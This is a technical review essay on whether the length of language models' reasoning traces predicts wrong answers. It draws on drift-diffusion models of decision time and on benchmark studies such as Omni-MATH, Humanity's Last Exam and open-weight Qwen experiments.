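The person takes the same average time on the easiest and hardest problems in the table, but gets 99% of the easiest and 56% of the hardest right. An observer therefore can't tell from a quick answer alone whether the problem was very easy or very hard. Gonçalves gives the example of exams, where students who hand in their work early tend to do either much better or much worse than the rest.

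Giving up can also reverse the usual link between time and error. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of the three problems in the table. With the fixed boundary, errors take longer on average than right answers (0.161 units of time compared with 0.109). With adjusted boundaries, errors take less time (0.055 compared with 0.069). None of these problems is misleading and the person starts without a bias, so giving up is another source of fast errors.

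Gonçalves extends the model by letting people choose how hard to work and assuming that effort is easier for more able people. They therefore work harder, which has the same effect as more informative evidence. More able people are always more accurate, but they are faster on simple problems and slower on complex ones. If greater ability doubles the effective drift, the average time on the hardest problem in the table rises from 0.031 to 0.101, and accuracy rises from 56% to 72%. On the easiest problem, the time falls to 0.010. Gonçalves cites several psychological studies that found this pattern. If it also holds for language models, a stronger model could write longer traces than a weaker one on hard questions and shorter traces on easy ones.

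### A test based on incentives

Agranov, Schotter and Trevino (2026) note that when a problem has a known correct answer, a researcher can measure its complexity by counting people's errors. Often nobody knows the correct answer, or it depends on each person's tastes. For these cases, Gonçalves proposes paying people a small bonus for choosing a particular option and measuring how much more often they choose it. The increase is larger for more complex problems. People who have solved an easy problem are nearly certain of the answer, so a small bonus rarely changes their choice, whereas people who are close to guessing have little reason to turn it down.

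In the example above, a bonus worth 2% of a right answer raises the share choosing the favoured option from 50% to about 58% on the hardest problem. The increase is about half a percentage point on the middle problem and about a hundredth of a point on the easiest. The test therefore separates the two problems that take equally long. It also works on data pooled from people with different preferences, as long as the mix of preferences is the same for both problems. The test requires people to respond to the bonus as the choice model assumes, so a researcher would have to establish that a language model responds to payoffs in the same way before using the test on it.

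### The value of another step

Gonçalves's stopping rule is one case of a more general principle, the value-of-computation rule: continue thinking while the expected gain from another step exceeds its cost. Wang writes a one-step version, following work by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald from 1991, as

value of another step = E[V(next state) − V(current state)] − κ

where V is the expected payoff from stopping with the best answer available, E is the average over what the next step might reveal, and κ is the cost of the step. Difficulty matters only through the expected gain. A hard problem with a promising next step is worth continuing, and one with no promising step is not. A quick failure can therefore be a sensible decision to stop, and a long failure can come from a search that was worth trying but did not succeed.

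A person who looks only one step ahead may stop too early. Someone who is 60% sure of an answer may know that no single small piece of evidence could change their mind, so the next step seems useless, even though a hundred such steps might well do so. Gonçalves's solution avoids this by taking all future steps into account.

Researchers disagree about whether language models spend tokens in line with this rule. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) argue in *Are More Tokens Rational?* that models do, even without training that penalizes length. They gave DeepSeek and Qwen models logic problems with 3 to 16 variables, two of which determined an outcome, and the models had to find that pair. The models mostly checked pairs one by one when there were few variables, but shifted towards using each observation to rule out many pairs at once as the number of variables grew. The shift was smaller for logical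 functions where an observation rules out fewer pairs.

This is evidence that the models choose efficient methods, but we can learn little from it about when they stop. Response length grew in proportion to the number of variables and observations. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, stayed almost perfectly accurate throughout, so the experiment contained no problems worth abandoning for that model.

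In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 decide what to do with simulated laboratory samples, where they could calculate the best decision exactly. With no deadline, letting the model reason first cut its average loss relative to the best decision from 0.268 to 0.057. Raising the effort setting further brought no detectable improvement, although high effort raised the cost per decision by about a third. In a separate set of accept-or-reject decisions, the researchers measured the value of each answer relative to always rejecting the sample. Answers with more than 400 reasoning tokens were worth about ten times as much as those with none. That pattern would fit a model that reasons longer where reasoning helps more, but it does not show that the extra tokens produced the gain, because the researchers did not compare these answers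 with what the model would have answered without them.

Other results suggest that models often reason more than they need to. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of reasoning-enabled runs, and that higher effort often improved accuracy only slightly. Xue and colleagues point out that counting letters is a simple, familiar operation that should need little extra computation, yet the models in their experiment used tokens to work through it on every trial. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that models kept reasoning far beyond the point where a correct answer could first be recovered from the trace. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* found that more capable models did not do substantially better on a similar measure.

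Those last two findings depend on an answer key, which shows the researcher that the first answer was right. The model doesn't have the key, so some checking may be worthwhile. Wang proposes a more direct test, which is to run the same model on the same question many times with randomly assigned token budgets and measure how accuracy changes. If accuracy rises with the budget, long failed traces may be part of a policy that improves accuracy on average, but if it levels off, the additional tokens are contributing little.

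Training can also penalise long reasoning. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes a method by De Sabbata and colleagues that rewards a model for how much its reasoning raises the probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty for each token. The trained models wrote shorter reasoning for easier problems and longer reasoning for harder ones, which matches only the easier side of the inverted U. If a problem were so hard that reasoning didn't raise the probability of the correct answer, the same reward would favour writing almost nothing.

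### Knowing how hard the problem is

The inverted U depends on people knowing how hard a problem is before they start. Gonçalves (2026) states in a later version of *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* that time rises with complexity if people do not adjust their stopping rule to the problem.

People do not always know how hard a trial is. *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes* (2016) discusses earlier experiments whose authors concluded that people spend too long on hard trials with low rewards. Those experiments mixed easy and hard trials with no cue to distinguish them, so participants may have sensibly used a single boundary that fell with time.

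For language models, the assumption requires both that the model has information about the difficulty and that this information affects when it stops. Good evidence supports the first requirement. Researchers test it with probes, which are simple statistical models trained to predict something from a language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) found that probes could predict how hard people find competition mathematics problems, with a correlation of up to 0.88, although it notes that models do poorly when asked directly to predict difficulty.

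But a model needs an estimate of how hard a problem is for itself, not for people. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) predicted both kinds of difficulty from activations recorded before the model began its answer. The predictions had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. For GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, the correlation with success rate fell from 0.58 at low reasoning effort to 0.40 at high effort. Measurement may explain part of that fall, since the researchers estimated each success rate from only five attempts, and success rates vary little when a model solves nearly every problem.

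Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Before You Fail*, report much more accurate predictions. Their probes predicted which questions four reasoning models would solve with 97% to 99% accuracy, before the models had written anything. The main data came from only about 120 competition problems of very unequal difficulty, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may partly detect difficulty. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) makes the same criticism of most research in this area. This is a serious objection to claims that a probe can detect a particular attempt going wrong, but it matters less here because difficulty is what Gonçalves's decision-maker has to know.

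The same experiments gave evidence against the second part of the assumption. The models reached the 4,096-token limit on at least 97% of the questions they failed. When told to admit defeat and not spend too long on overly difficult problems, they still reached it on 85% to 100% of their failures. The limit is tight for competition mathematics, so some of these attempts might have ended on their own with a higher one. Still, the models had usable information about their chances of success and did not stop early because of it. There are exceptions, and *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) interprets a drop in tokens on some very complex puzzles as a model giving up.

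Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to decide when the model should give up. When the probe predicted failure, they inserted a statement that the question was beyond the model's ability and had the model give a brief outline instead. For one model, QwQ-32B, the average length on questions it failed fell from 4,096 tokens to 262, with no loss of overall accuracy. These responses state openly that the model can't solve the question, so a user would know not to rely on them. If a model learned to give up equally early but still stated an answer, it would produce short traces on the questions it was most likely to get wrong, and a warning based on long traces would miss them.

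## Length and accuracy on Omni-MATH and Humanity's Last Exam

The idea that trace length is informative about accuracy only within a certain range of difficulty comes from an experiment that Vanhoyweghen and colleagues published in August 2025. Two reasoning models made more errors when their traces were longer on a benchmark where they were right about 70% of the time, but not on one where they were right about 9% of the time.

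### The two benchmarks and the grading

The models were DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose full reasoning traces users could read. The easier benchmark, Omni-MATH, has 4,428 mathematics problems, many at olympiad level, labelled by difficulty. The harder one, Humanity's Last Exam, has expert-written questions in more than a hundred subjects. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues removed questions with images and those with multiple-choice answers from the exam. They report that 2,088 questions remained, but subtracting the 316 and 412 they removed from the original 3,000 leaves 2,272.

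An automatic mathematics grader, Omni-Judge, marked the Omni-MATH answers. For Humanity's Last Exam, a human expert and OpenAI's o3-mini each marked every answer, and the researchers kept only the answers on which the two agreed, about 94%. The discarded answers are a concern because they were at least two thirds as numerous as the right ones. The paper reports a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, of 0.87 to 0.88. But two graders who each accept about 9% of answers would agree 84% of the time by chance, so 94% agreement would put kappa nearer 0.6.

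DeepSeek-R1 solved 72.5% of the Omni-MATH problems, and its accuracy fell by 6.2 percentage points for every extra 1,000 words in the trace. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 69.1%, and its accuracy fell by 3 points per 1,000 words. On Humanity's Last Exam, they scored 8.6% and 9.2% respectively, and accuracy fluctuated widely at every trace length without a trend.

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues describe Claude as more robust to long reasoning, but Claude also wrote longer traces in general. If a model gave the same answers with traces twice as long, it would lose half as much accuracy per 1,000 words, but ranking its answers by length would give the same order. The gap between 6.2 and 3 points therefore doesn't show that length is a weaker signal for Claude.

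### Words such as "guess" and "stuck"

The researchers also looked for words associated with wrong answers. For each word that appeared in at least 300 traces for every model and benchmark, they divided the accuracy of answers whose traces contained the word by the average accuracy. Across the four combinations of model and benchmark, this ratio averaged 0.59 for "complexity", 0.67 for "guess", 0.70 for "stuck" and 0.72 for "hard". When DeepSeek-R1 used "guess" on an Omni-MATH problem, it was right about 30% of the time. On Humanity's Last Exam, its accuracy was about 6% when it used the word, compared with about 9% on average, with a wide margin of error.

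A longer trace has more chances to contain any given word, so these ratios partly measure length. The list of harmful words includes "an", "on" and "be", which hardly express doubt. Omni-MATH traces containing "an" were 5% to 8% less accurate than average in relative terms, but Humanity's Last Exam traces containing it were only 1% less accurate. This difference is consistent with such words indicating length, which mattered only on Omni-MATH.

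The share of sentences that contain a hedge such as "perhaps" or "might" avoids this problem. Its correlation with accuracy on Omni-MATH was −0.24 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.14 for Claude. On Humanity's Last Exam it was −0.10 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.04 for Claude, though the Claude result could be due to chance. So hedging was also a weaker signal on the harder benchmark, but it did not disappear for DeepSeek-R1.

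Vanhoyweghen and colleagues then trained small neural networks to predict whether an answer was right. The inputs were 25 harmful words, alone or combined with trace length, hedging and swings in emotional tone. They tested each network on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, both from the benchmark used in training and from the other one. Adding length to the words made the predictions worse on both benchmarks. But the words already carry some information about length, so this result doesn't show how well length alone would predict whether an answer is right.

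A much simpler rule did nearly as well as the networks. It marks an answer as wrong if any of the five most harmful words appears in the trace. The researchers scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect prediction.

| Method | Humanity's Last Exam | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network using 25 words | 0.229 | 0.354 |
| Five-word rule | 0.215 | 0.305 |
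| Model's stated confidence | 0.085 | 0.065 |

The published counts imply that the five-word rule has an AUROC of about 0.61 on the exam and 0.65 on Omni-MATH. The exam figure comes from only 70 right and 70 wrong answers. The researchers also seem to have chosen the words using all the data, including the answers they later used for testing, which would make the rule look more accurate than it is.

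The comparison puts stated confidence at a disadvantage. The researchers used each stated percentage as the probability that a coin toss would label the answer correct. Because the models were nearly always confident, this method labeled 139 of the 140 exam answers as correct. Stated confidence might still rank answers usefully if those given 99% were right more often than those given 90%, but the coin toss can't detect that.

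The rule's results depend on the share of answers that are right, which is not half in real sets. On Humanity's Last Exam, where about 9% of answers are right, the rule would flag roughly 640 of every 1,000 answers, and only 14% of the unflagged ones would be right. On Omni-MATH, it would flag about 400 of every 1,000, of which 45% would be wrong, and 81% of the rest would be right. The rule is therefore a reasonable first filter on Omni-MATH but gives little protection against wrong answers on the exam.

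### Controlling for difficulty on Omni-MATH

If long traces go with errors because hard problems produce both, the link should weaken among problems of similar difficulty. Ballon, Algaba and Ginis (2025) tested this on Omni-MATH in *The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models*. They ran OpenAI's o1-mini, and o3-mini at medium and high reasoning effort, and counted reasoning tokens instead of words. They then used logistic regression to predict whether an answer was right from the number of tokens, with or without separate terms for four difficulty tiers and for the branch of mathematics.

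| Model | Change in log-odds per 1,000 tokens, no controls | Same, with controls | Accuracy lost per 1,000 tokens, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | −0.185 | −0.161 | 3.16 points |
| o3-mini, medium effort | −0.125 | −0.108 | 1.96 points |
| o3-mini, high effort | −0.058 | −0.051 | 0.81 points |

The controls weakened the link, as the accumulator models predict, but only by about an eighth. Either differences in difficulty explain little of the link, or the tiers measure difficulty badly. The tiers do seem to be a poor guide to what is hard for a model. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 solved 82% of tier 1, 70% of tier 2, 66% of tier 3 and 67% of tier 4, and that Claude did better on tier 4 than on tier 3. Problems within a tier can differ widely in difficulty for a given model, so difficulty could explain the link that remains after the controls.

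Ballon and colleagues offer two explanations for the link between longer reasoning and lower accuracy. Models may reason longer about problems they cannot solve, or longer reasoning may itself create more chances for error. The accumulator models with varying drift are a version of the first explanation. Comparing problems of different difficulty cannot rule out the second, but comparing repeated attempts at the same problem could help.

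The o3-mini results also show why slopes per token are hard to compare. The model used slightly more than twice as many tokens at high effort as at medium effort, on both easy and hard problems. This increase in token use accounts for most of the difference between 1.96 and 0.81 points.

The difference between o1-mini and o3-mini at medium effort is harder to explain this way, since their token counts had very similar distributions. The log-odds fell about a third less steeply for o3-mini, the stronger model. The simple model predicts the opposite, because raising the mean drift alone in the pooled-drift formula makes the log-odds fall more steeply with time. To explain the shallower slope, greater capability would also have to narrow the spread of drift rates or change how the AI model uses tokens. Ballon and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation and suggest that o3-mini overthinks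 less.

### Why length showed no pattern on the exam

The line may be flat because of a floor effect, since accuracy cannot fall far from 9%. To estimate the size of this effect, we can assume that length changes the odds of a right answer by the same proportion on both benchmarks. A 6.2-point fall in DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on Omni-MATH cuts the odds by about a quarter. The same cut would lower an accuracy of 9% by only 2 points, and Claude's 3-point loss would shrink to about 1 point.

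The accuracy curves include groups with as few as 30 answers. At 9% accuracy, the typical sampling error in a group that small is 5 points, which could easily hide a 2-point difference between neighbouring groups. But the losses would add up with length, so traces 5,000 words longer would be right about 2% of the time instead of 9%. That difference should be visible in groups of several hundred answers. An AUROC for length alone would be a better test.

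The floor probably isn't the whole explanation, because hedging kept some of its predictive value for DeepSeek-R1 on the same questions. Length did not improve the neural networks on these questions, but this adds little evidence because it did not improve them on Omni-MATH either.

The way the organisers chose the exam's questions suggests another reason. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) explains that they ran every proposed question through leading models before a human reviewed it. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, with o1-mini and o1-preview added for questions without images. A question with an exact answer could proceed only if all of them got it wrong. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. The best 550 questions earned prizes of $500 or $5,000, which gave contributors a reason to find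 questions the models could not answer.

The drift-diffusion model can show what such a filter does to the mixed set in which the mean drift, its standard deviation, the boundary and the noise are all 1. A person answers every question once, and only the 22% they get wrong stay in the set. The filter multiplies the share of questions with drift v by the probability of an error, 1/(1 + exp(2v)). The result is proportional to exp(−v²/2)/cosh v, where cosh v is (exp(v) + exp(−v))/2. It is the same for v and −v, so the mean drift of the remaining questions is exactly zero. The table shows how the person does on a fresh attempt if each question keeps the same drift.

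| Questions kept | Overall accuracy | Accuracy at t = 0.25 | Accuracy at t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 78% | 83% | 66% |
| Those failed once | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Those failed twice | 35% | 32% | 39% |

One round of filtering removes the link between time and error, and a second round reverses it. The link disappears after the first round because the remaining misleading questions balance the ones the person can usually answer but happened to get wrong.

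The same thing may have happened with Humanity's Last Exam, but this is an inference from how the organisers built the exam. Nobody has measured drift rates on its questions. The example has only two possible answers, while the exam's questions are open-ended. The organisers did not use DeepSeek-R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet to filter questions, so the argument applies to those two models only if different models fail the same questions.

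The exam's early scores suggest that they often do. Phan and colleagues report that o1, one of the filtering models, scored 8.0%, and that DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.5% on the questions without images. They attribute the scores above zero to noise, because a model that failed a question once may get it right the next time.

It is less clear whether most of the exam's questions mislead models or just leave them without evidence. Both models that Vanhoyweghen and colleagues tested stated high confidence in their wrong answers, which would fit misleading evidence. But they also hedged in about 20% of their sentences on the exam and 10% on Omni-MATH, which would fit weak evidence. If most questions were misleading, short traces should have been wrong more often than long ones, but the curves do not show this.

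Questions with faulty answer keys would look like misleading questions. A model that quickly finds the true answer to one gets marked wrong, and the filter favours these questions because good models rarely give the answer in the key. After two rounds of checks, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues used the earlier release of 3,000 questions, before a public clean-up reduced it to 2,500. Disagreement doesn't prove an answer wrong, but at 9% accuracy even a modest number of wrong keys could distort the comparison.

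A lack of spread in difficulty could also flatten the line, but it has little effect in the worked example, where filtering once reduces the standard deviation of drift only from 1 to 0.77. The flat line there comes almost entirely from the mean drift. The exam's questions also vary in difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 got 9% right in mathematics and 2% in chemistry, though the chemistry figure comes from just 63 questions.

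On Humanity's Last Exam, differences between subjects could hide a link between length and accuracy within each subject. The models do better than average on mathematics, so if mathematics questions also produce longer traces than questions of fact, this could offset a fall in accuracy with length within mathematics. The problem is smaller on Omni-MATH, which has only one subject. Analysing the exam's mathematics questions separately would remove much of the problem, and about 800 questions per model should be enough for a rough answer.

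These explanations could all be partly right, and two benchmarks are not enough to separate them. Omni-MATH and Humanity's Last Exam differ in subject, answer format, grading and question selection, as well as in difficulty. The models also found neither benchmark very easy, so the comparison gives no evidence about the easy end of the difficulty band. A wider test on ten datasets comes closer to showing such a band.

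### Current scores and what should change

The best models no longer score near zero on Humanity's Last Exam. By early 2026 they were scoring around 50%, according to the science news site Neuroscience News in *Humanity's Last Exam*. The exam's organisers have since produced HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. In October, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) reported HLE-Diamond scores of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5, 64% for GPT-6 Astra, 60% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 37% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The question set differs from the one used in 2025, so the rise from 9% to 68% is not an exact measure of progress.

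The strongest models now do about as well on HLE-Diamond as the 2025 models did on Omni-MATH. If the flat line came from the floor or from a mean drift near zero, these models' accuracy should now fall as traces get longer. The effect of the original filter should also have faded, because the new models can answer many questions that the 2024 models got wrong. As scores approach 100%, the fall in accuracy with trace length should shrink again, while the AUROC may stay well above 0.5.

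HLE-Diamond also allows a comparison within one benchmark. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, half of its questions test reasoning and half test knowledge, all with open answers and without tools. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 78% on the reasoning half, but 58% and 50% on the knowledge half. The theory clearly predicts slow errors on the reasoning half. On the knowledge half, it predicts slow errors if a model that lacks a fact searches for it at length, and fast errors if the model makes a quick, confident guess.

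Running weak and strong models on the same HLE-Diamond questions would vary accuracy while holding subject, format and grading constant. If length still showed no pattern at 60% accuracy, neither the floor nor a mean drift near zero could explain the flat line, and the mixture of subjects would become a more likely cause. Unlike the word filter, this test would also work for models whose reasoning text is hidden, because it requires only token counts and grades.

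## Trace length as a confidence score in open-weight models

Omni-MATH and Humanity's Last Exam differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show how the link between trace length and error depends on difficulty. Devic and colleagues covered a wider range of difficulty. They tested six reasoning models on ten sets of questions, with accuracies from 37% to 90%, and found that trace length predicted errors about as well as the models' own statements of confidence did. The models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and the researchers could also test the models these were developed from.

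### Six reasoning models and ten sets of questions

All six models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that developers trained further to reason. Four have 32 billion parameters and two have 7 billion. Eight of the question sets are multiple-choice and cover subjects such as medicine, science and general knowledge. The other two, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, ask for short factual answers. The researchers drew 1,000 questions from each set and had another language model grade the answers.

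The researchers compared trace length with the confidence the models stated when prompted. One prompt asked for a phrase such as "highly likely", another for a number from 0 to 100, and a third for up to five candidate answers with a number for each. The researchers also added the two scores after rescaling both to the same average and spread. The table gives AUROCs for the 32-billion-parameter models, averaged over the ten sets and three prompts.

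| Model | Stated confidence | Trace length | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (before reasoning training) | 0.685 | 0.601 | 0.684 |
| iw-SFT | 0.725 | 0.732 | 0.762 |
| OpenThinker2 | 0.723 | 0.745 | 0.772 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.726 | 0.715 | 0.756 |
| R1-Distill | 0.698 | 0.672 | 0.731 |

For every reasoning model in the table, trace length scores within 0.03 of stated confidence. The sum of the two did best in 110 of 120 combinations of model, prompt and question set, so length carries some information that stated confidence does not. Length was a much weaker signal in Qwen2.5 itself. Qwen2.5 was 67% accurate and the reasoning models were 69% to 71% accurate, so better accuracy is unlikely to explain the difference. The gap between the reasoning models and Qwen2.5 was smaller at 7 billion parameters, where length averaged 0.67 and 0.62 for the two reasoning models and 0.57 for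 Qwen2.5.

Using trace length as a confidence score requires no special prompt. When the researchers asked three of the larger models only for an answer, the average AUROC of trace length changed by at most 0.005. In another answer-only run, with OpenThinker2, trace length had an average AUROC of 0.728, ranging from 0.616 on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, to 0.810 on TriviaQA.

The main runs stopped every response at 4,096 tokens, which could make trace length look more useful as a confidence score than it is. A response cut off before giving an answer is both long and wrong, but users need no warning about it because they can see that the answer is missing. The further run with OpenThinker2 allowed 8,192 tokens, and its average was less than 0.01 lower than under the 4,096-token limit. Unfinished responses therefore probably explain little of the signal for that model.

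Devic and colleagues caution that their findings might depend on peculiarities of Qwen2.5. Later tests on other models showed a signal of similar strength. *U-Space* excluded unfinished responses and reported an average AUROC of 0.686 for length across Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1 on four benchmarks. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast, on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Length had an average AUROC of 0.696, stated confidence averaged 0.745, and the two combined averaged 0.775.

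### Accuracy and the strength of the signal

The accumulator models predict that the fall in accuracy from short traces to long ones is largest on sets of medium difficulty. Devic and colleagues report AUROCs instead of falls in accuracy, but an AUROC and an overall accuracy together give a rough estimate of the fall. The last two columns below estimate how often OpenThinker2 is right in the shorter and longer halves of its traces, assuming that the logarithm of trace length is normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong answers.

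| Question set | Accuracy | AUROC of length | Shorter half right | Longer half right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 90% | 0.82 | 98% | 83% |
| MedQA | 84% | 0.78 | 95% | 74% |
| SciQ | 84% | 0.76 | 94% | 74% |
| TriviaQA | 78% | 0.84 | 94% | 62% |
| MMLU-Pro without mathematics | 73% | 0.80 | 90% | 56% |
| Folktexts | 72% | 0.64 | 80% | 64% |
| MedMCQA | 67% | 0.72 | 81% | 53% |
| MediQ | 62% | 0.70 | 76% | 48% |
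| NonambigQA | 54% | 0.73 | 71% | 37% |
| SuperGPQA | 46% | 0.58 | 52% | 40% |

The estimated fall in accuracy is about 15 points on the easiest set and 12 on the hardest, but more than 30 on three of the sets in between. The theory predicts these larger falls at intermediate difficulty. MMLU also fits the prediction that AUROC can stay high where accuracy has little room to fall. Its AUROC is nearly as high as TriviaQA's, but its estimated fall is less than half as large.

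Across the ten sets, the AUROC of length tended to rise with accuracy. The correlations were between 0.63 and 0.74 for the three reasoning models that Devic and colleagues analysed this way. The drift-diffusion model also predicts this rise when the mean drift increases, but it fits the size of the effect badly. In the earlier example with normally distributed drift rates, the AUROC was 0.59 at 78% accuracy, far below the 0.84 on TriviaQA.

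A wider normal spread of drift rates might not close the gap, because it would also add misleading questions, which produce fast errors. TriviaQA might be better described as a mixture of questions whose answers the model can recall and questions whose answers it can't, with few misleading ones. The model would answer the first kind quickly and correctly, but on the second kind it would search for a long time and then almost always guess wrong.

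Folktexts is an exception to the band, because accuracy is moderate but trace length is a weak signal. Each question describes a person from United States census data, with details such as age and education, and asks whether the person's income is above a certain level. These details don't determine income. If someone has the age and education of a high earner but earns little, the description strongly suggests the wrong answer, and a model may give it after little thought. These fast errors, like those on misleading questions, would offset the slow errors on people whose descriptions are ambiguous.

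### Forking tokens

Devic and colleagues explain the signal by the "forking tokens" in the extra text. At most points in a trace, one next token is far more probable than the rest, but at others the model spreads its probability over many tokens, and the trace could continue in quite different ways. Entropy is the usual measure of this spread, and forking tokens, such as "maybe", "perhaps" and "wait", tend to appear where it is high. Earlier research found that reasoning training increases the entropy at these tokens, and Devic and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning encourages a model to explore in this way. More forking tokens in a trace would then mean that the model was less certain.

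To test the idea, the researchers found the 50 tokens with the highest average entropy for each model and question set, and counted how often these tokens appeared in each trace. In OpenThinker2 the count had an average AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.728 for length. Even the count of the single best token averaged 0.724, and that token was "maybe" on seven of the ten sets. The researchers chose and scored the best token on the same graded answers, so the 0.724 is somewhat optimistic. But a fixed list of six words did about as well as length in all four larger reasoning models, although one of the six was the common word "or".

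The problem with this explanation is that a longer trace has room for more of every kind of token. In both reasoning models studied, the count of forking tokens had a median correlation with length well above 0.8. Adding the count to length in OpenThinker2 raised the AUROC only from 0.728 to 0.739. These results are consistent with forks making traces long, but also with long traces accumulating more forks.

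In other experiments, counts of uncertainty words predicted little once the effect of length was removed. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, counted hedging words in Qwen3-8B's answers to mathematics problems. Correcting for output length lowered the count's AUROC from 0.807 to 0.474, slightly below chance. *U-Space* counted how many different uncertainty words each trace contained. Among traces of similar length, this count had AUROCs of 0.52 for Gemma 4, 0.54 for Qwen3.5 and 0.59 for Magistral 1.1.

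Hedging words may still help predict errors when they are counted relative to other words. Althoubi found that hedges per token kept an AUROC of 0.611, although that rate could itself vary with length. Pandey and colleagues divided the number of hedges by one plus the number of phrases that signal checking, such as "let me check". Longer traces contain more of both, so much of the effect of length should cancel. This ratio had an average AUROC of 0.751, compared with 0.696 for length. Doubt that the model does not go on to check may therefore predict errors better than the total amount of doubt.

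In accumulator-model terms, forking tokens describe what happens along the path to a decision. Explaining why longer paths end in errors more often still requires varying drift rates, a collapsing boundary or an effect of training.

### Controls for difficulty and for GRPO

Devic and colleagues tested whether length merely reflects a question's difficulty. They gave OpenThinker2 10,000 problems from DeepMath, a collection of math problems that another language model had rated for difficulty. OpenThinker2 solved 86% of them, and its correct traces were longer on harder problems. Length still predicted errors better than chance within every difficulty level, though it tended to predict them less well on harder problems.

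The researchers conclude that length reflects more than difficulty. But as on Omni-MATH, problems with the same label can still differ in difficulty for a particular model. Under the pooled-drift formula, accuracy fell by 17 percentage points from fast answers to slow ones in the earlier example with a mean drift of 1. Within a difficulty level, it would still fall by 12 points if the labels accounted for half of the variance in drift rates, and by about 8 points if they accounted for three quarters.

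The theory therefore predicts a signal within a difficulty level unless the labels are nearly perfect. A collapsing boundary would also produce this signal, and the DeepMath results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

The second control concerned the training algorithm GRPO's bias toward long wrong answers. Devic and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems twice, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO, a variant that removes this bias, and tested both versions on the ten question sets. The average AUROC of length was 0.558 before training, 0.585 after GRPO and 0.591 after Dr. GRPO. The bias is evidently not needed for this gain, since AUROC rose slightly more without it.

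But the gain was small, and length after Dr. GRPO was still a much weaker signal than in the 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, where its average was between 0.67 and 0.75. Those models had been trained on the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1, directly or through another model. Devic and colleagues acknowledge that Skywork-OR1, whose reinforcement learning corrected for the bias, could have inherited a link between length and error from R1. The experiment shows that such a link can arise without the bias, but not how much the bias contributed to the stronger signals.

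The same experiment shows why average lengths can mislead. On TriviaQA, the GRPO model's wrong answers averaged 2,846 characters and its right answers 795. The medians were only 836 and 631, so a few very long wrong answers produced most of the gap. Dr. GRPO, which corrects the length bias, removed these extreme lengths and brought the averages much closer, to 1,314 and 1,003. Yet length separated right from wrong answers better after Dr. GRPO, with an AUROC of 0.683 compared with 0.643.

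### Switching reasoning off in the same model

Devic and colleagues argue that reasoning training makes length informative. Althoubi challenged this claim using Qwen3, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace. Both modes use the same learned weights, so comparing them avoids most of the differences between separate models. The experiment also included two reasoning models from the Olmo 3 family and two Gemma 3 models without reasoning training. Althoubi ran all eight configurations eight times on each of the 1,171 problems.

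On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with open answers, the AUROC of output length averaged 0.872 for the four configurations that reasoned and 0.878 for the four that did not. The highest value, 0.929, came from the larger Gemma 3 model. Althoubi had predicted in writing that reasoning would strengthen the link between length and error, and reports that the prediction failed.

But the two averages compare different model families. Turning on reasoning in the same Qwen3 weights raised the AUROC from 0.838 to 0.868 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.854 to 0.865 in the 32-billion-parameter model. Both changes are in the direction Althoubi predicted, but they are small and uncertain. With reasoning on, the smaller model gave two or more wrong answers on only 25 of the 500 problems, so a few problems could shift its AUROC noticeably.

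The drift-diffusion model also predicts a small rise in AUROC. Reasoning increased the smaller model's accuracy from 84% to 96%, and in the pooled-drift example a higher mean drift raises the AUROC. The smaller model's average response also grew from about 1,200 tokens to about 5,250, but a general increase in length does not by itself change the AUROC.

An AUROC of 0.868 is less useful than it looks when accuracy is 96%. Under the assumptions in the OpenThinker2 table, the shorter half of the responses would be right 99.5% of the time and the longer half 92%. This drop in accuracy is smaller than the one estimated for SuperGPQA, where the AUROC was only 0.58. A reviewer who checked the longer half of the MATH-500 responses would catch nearly all the errors, but would read about 12 right answers for each wrong one.

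Length did best on AMC, a set of 83 competition mathematics problems, where its AUROC reached 0.965. Some of the errors there were responses with no answer, many of which probably hit the 32,768-token limit. Such responses made up between 15% and 37% of the errors for the four reasoning configurations. Even if the share were 37% and every one of these responses were longer than every right answer, leaving them out would lower an AUROC of 0.965 only to about 0.94, so they cannot account for most of the signal.

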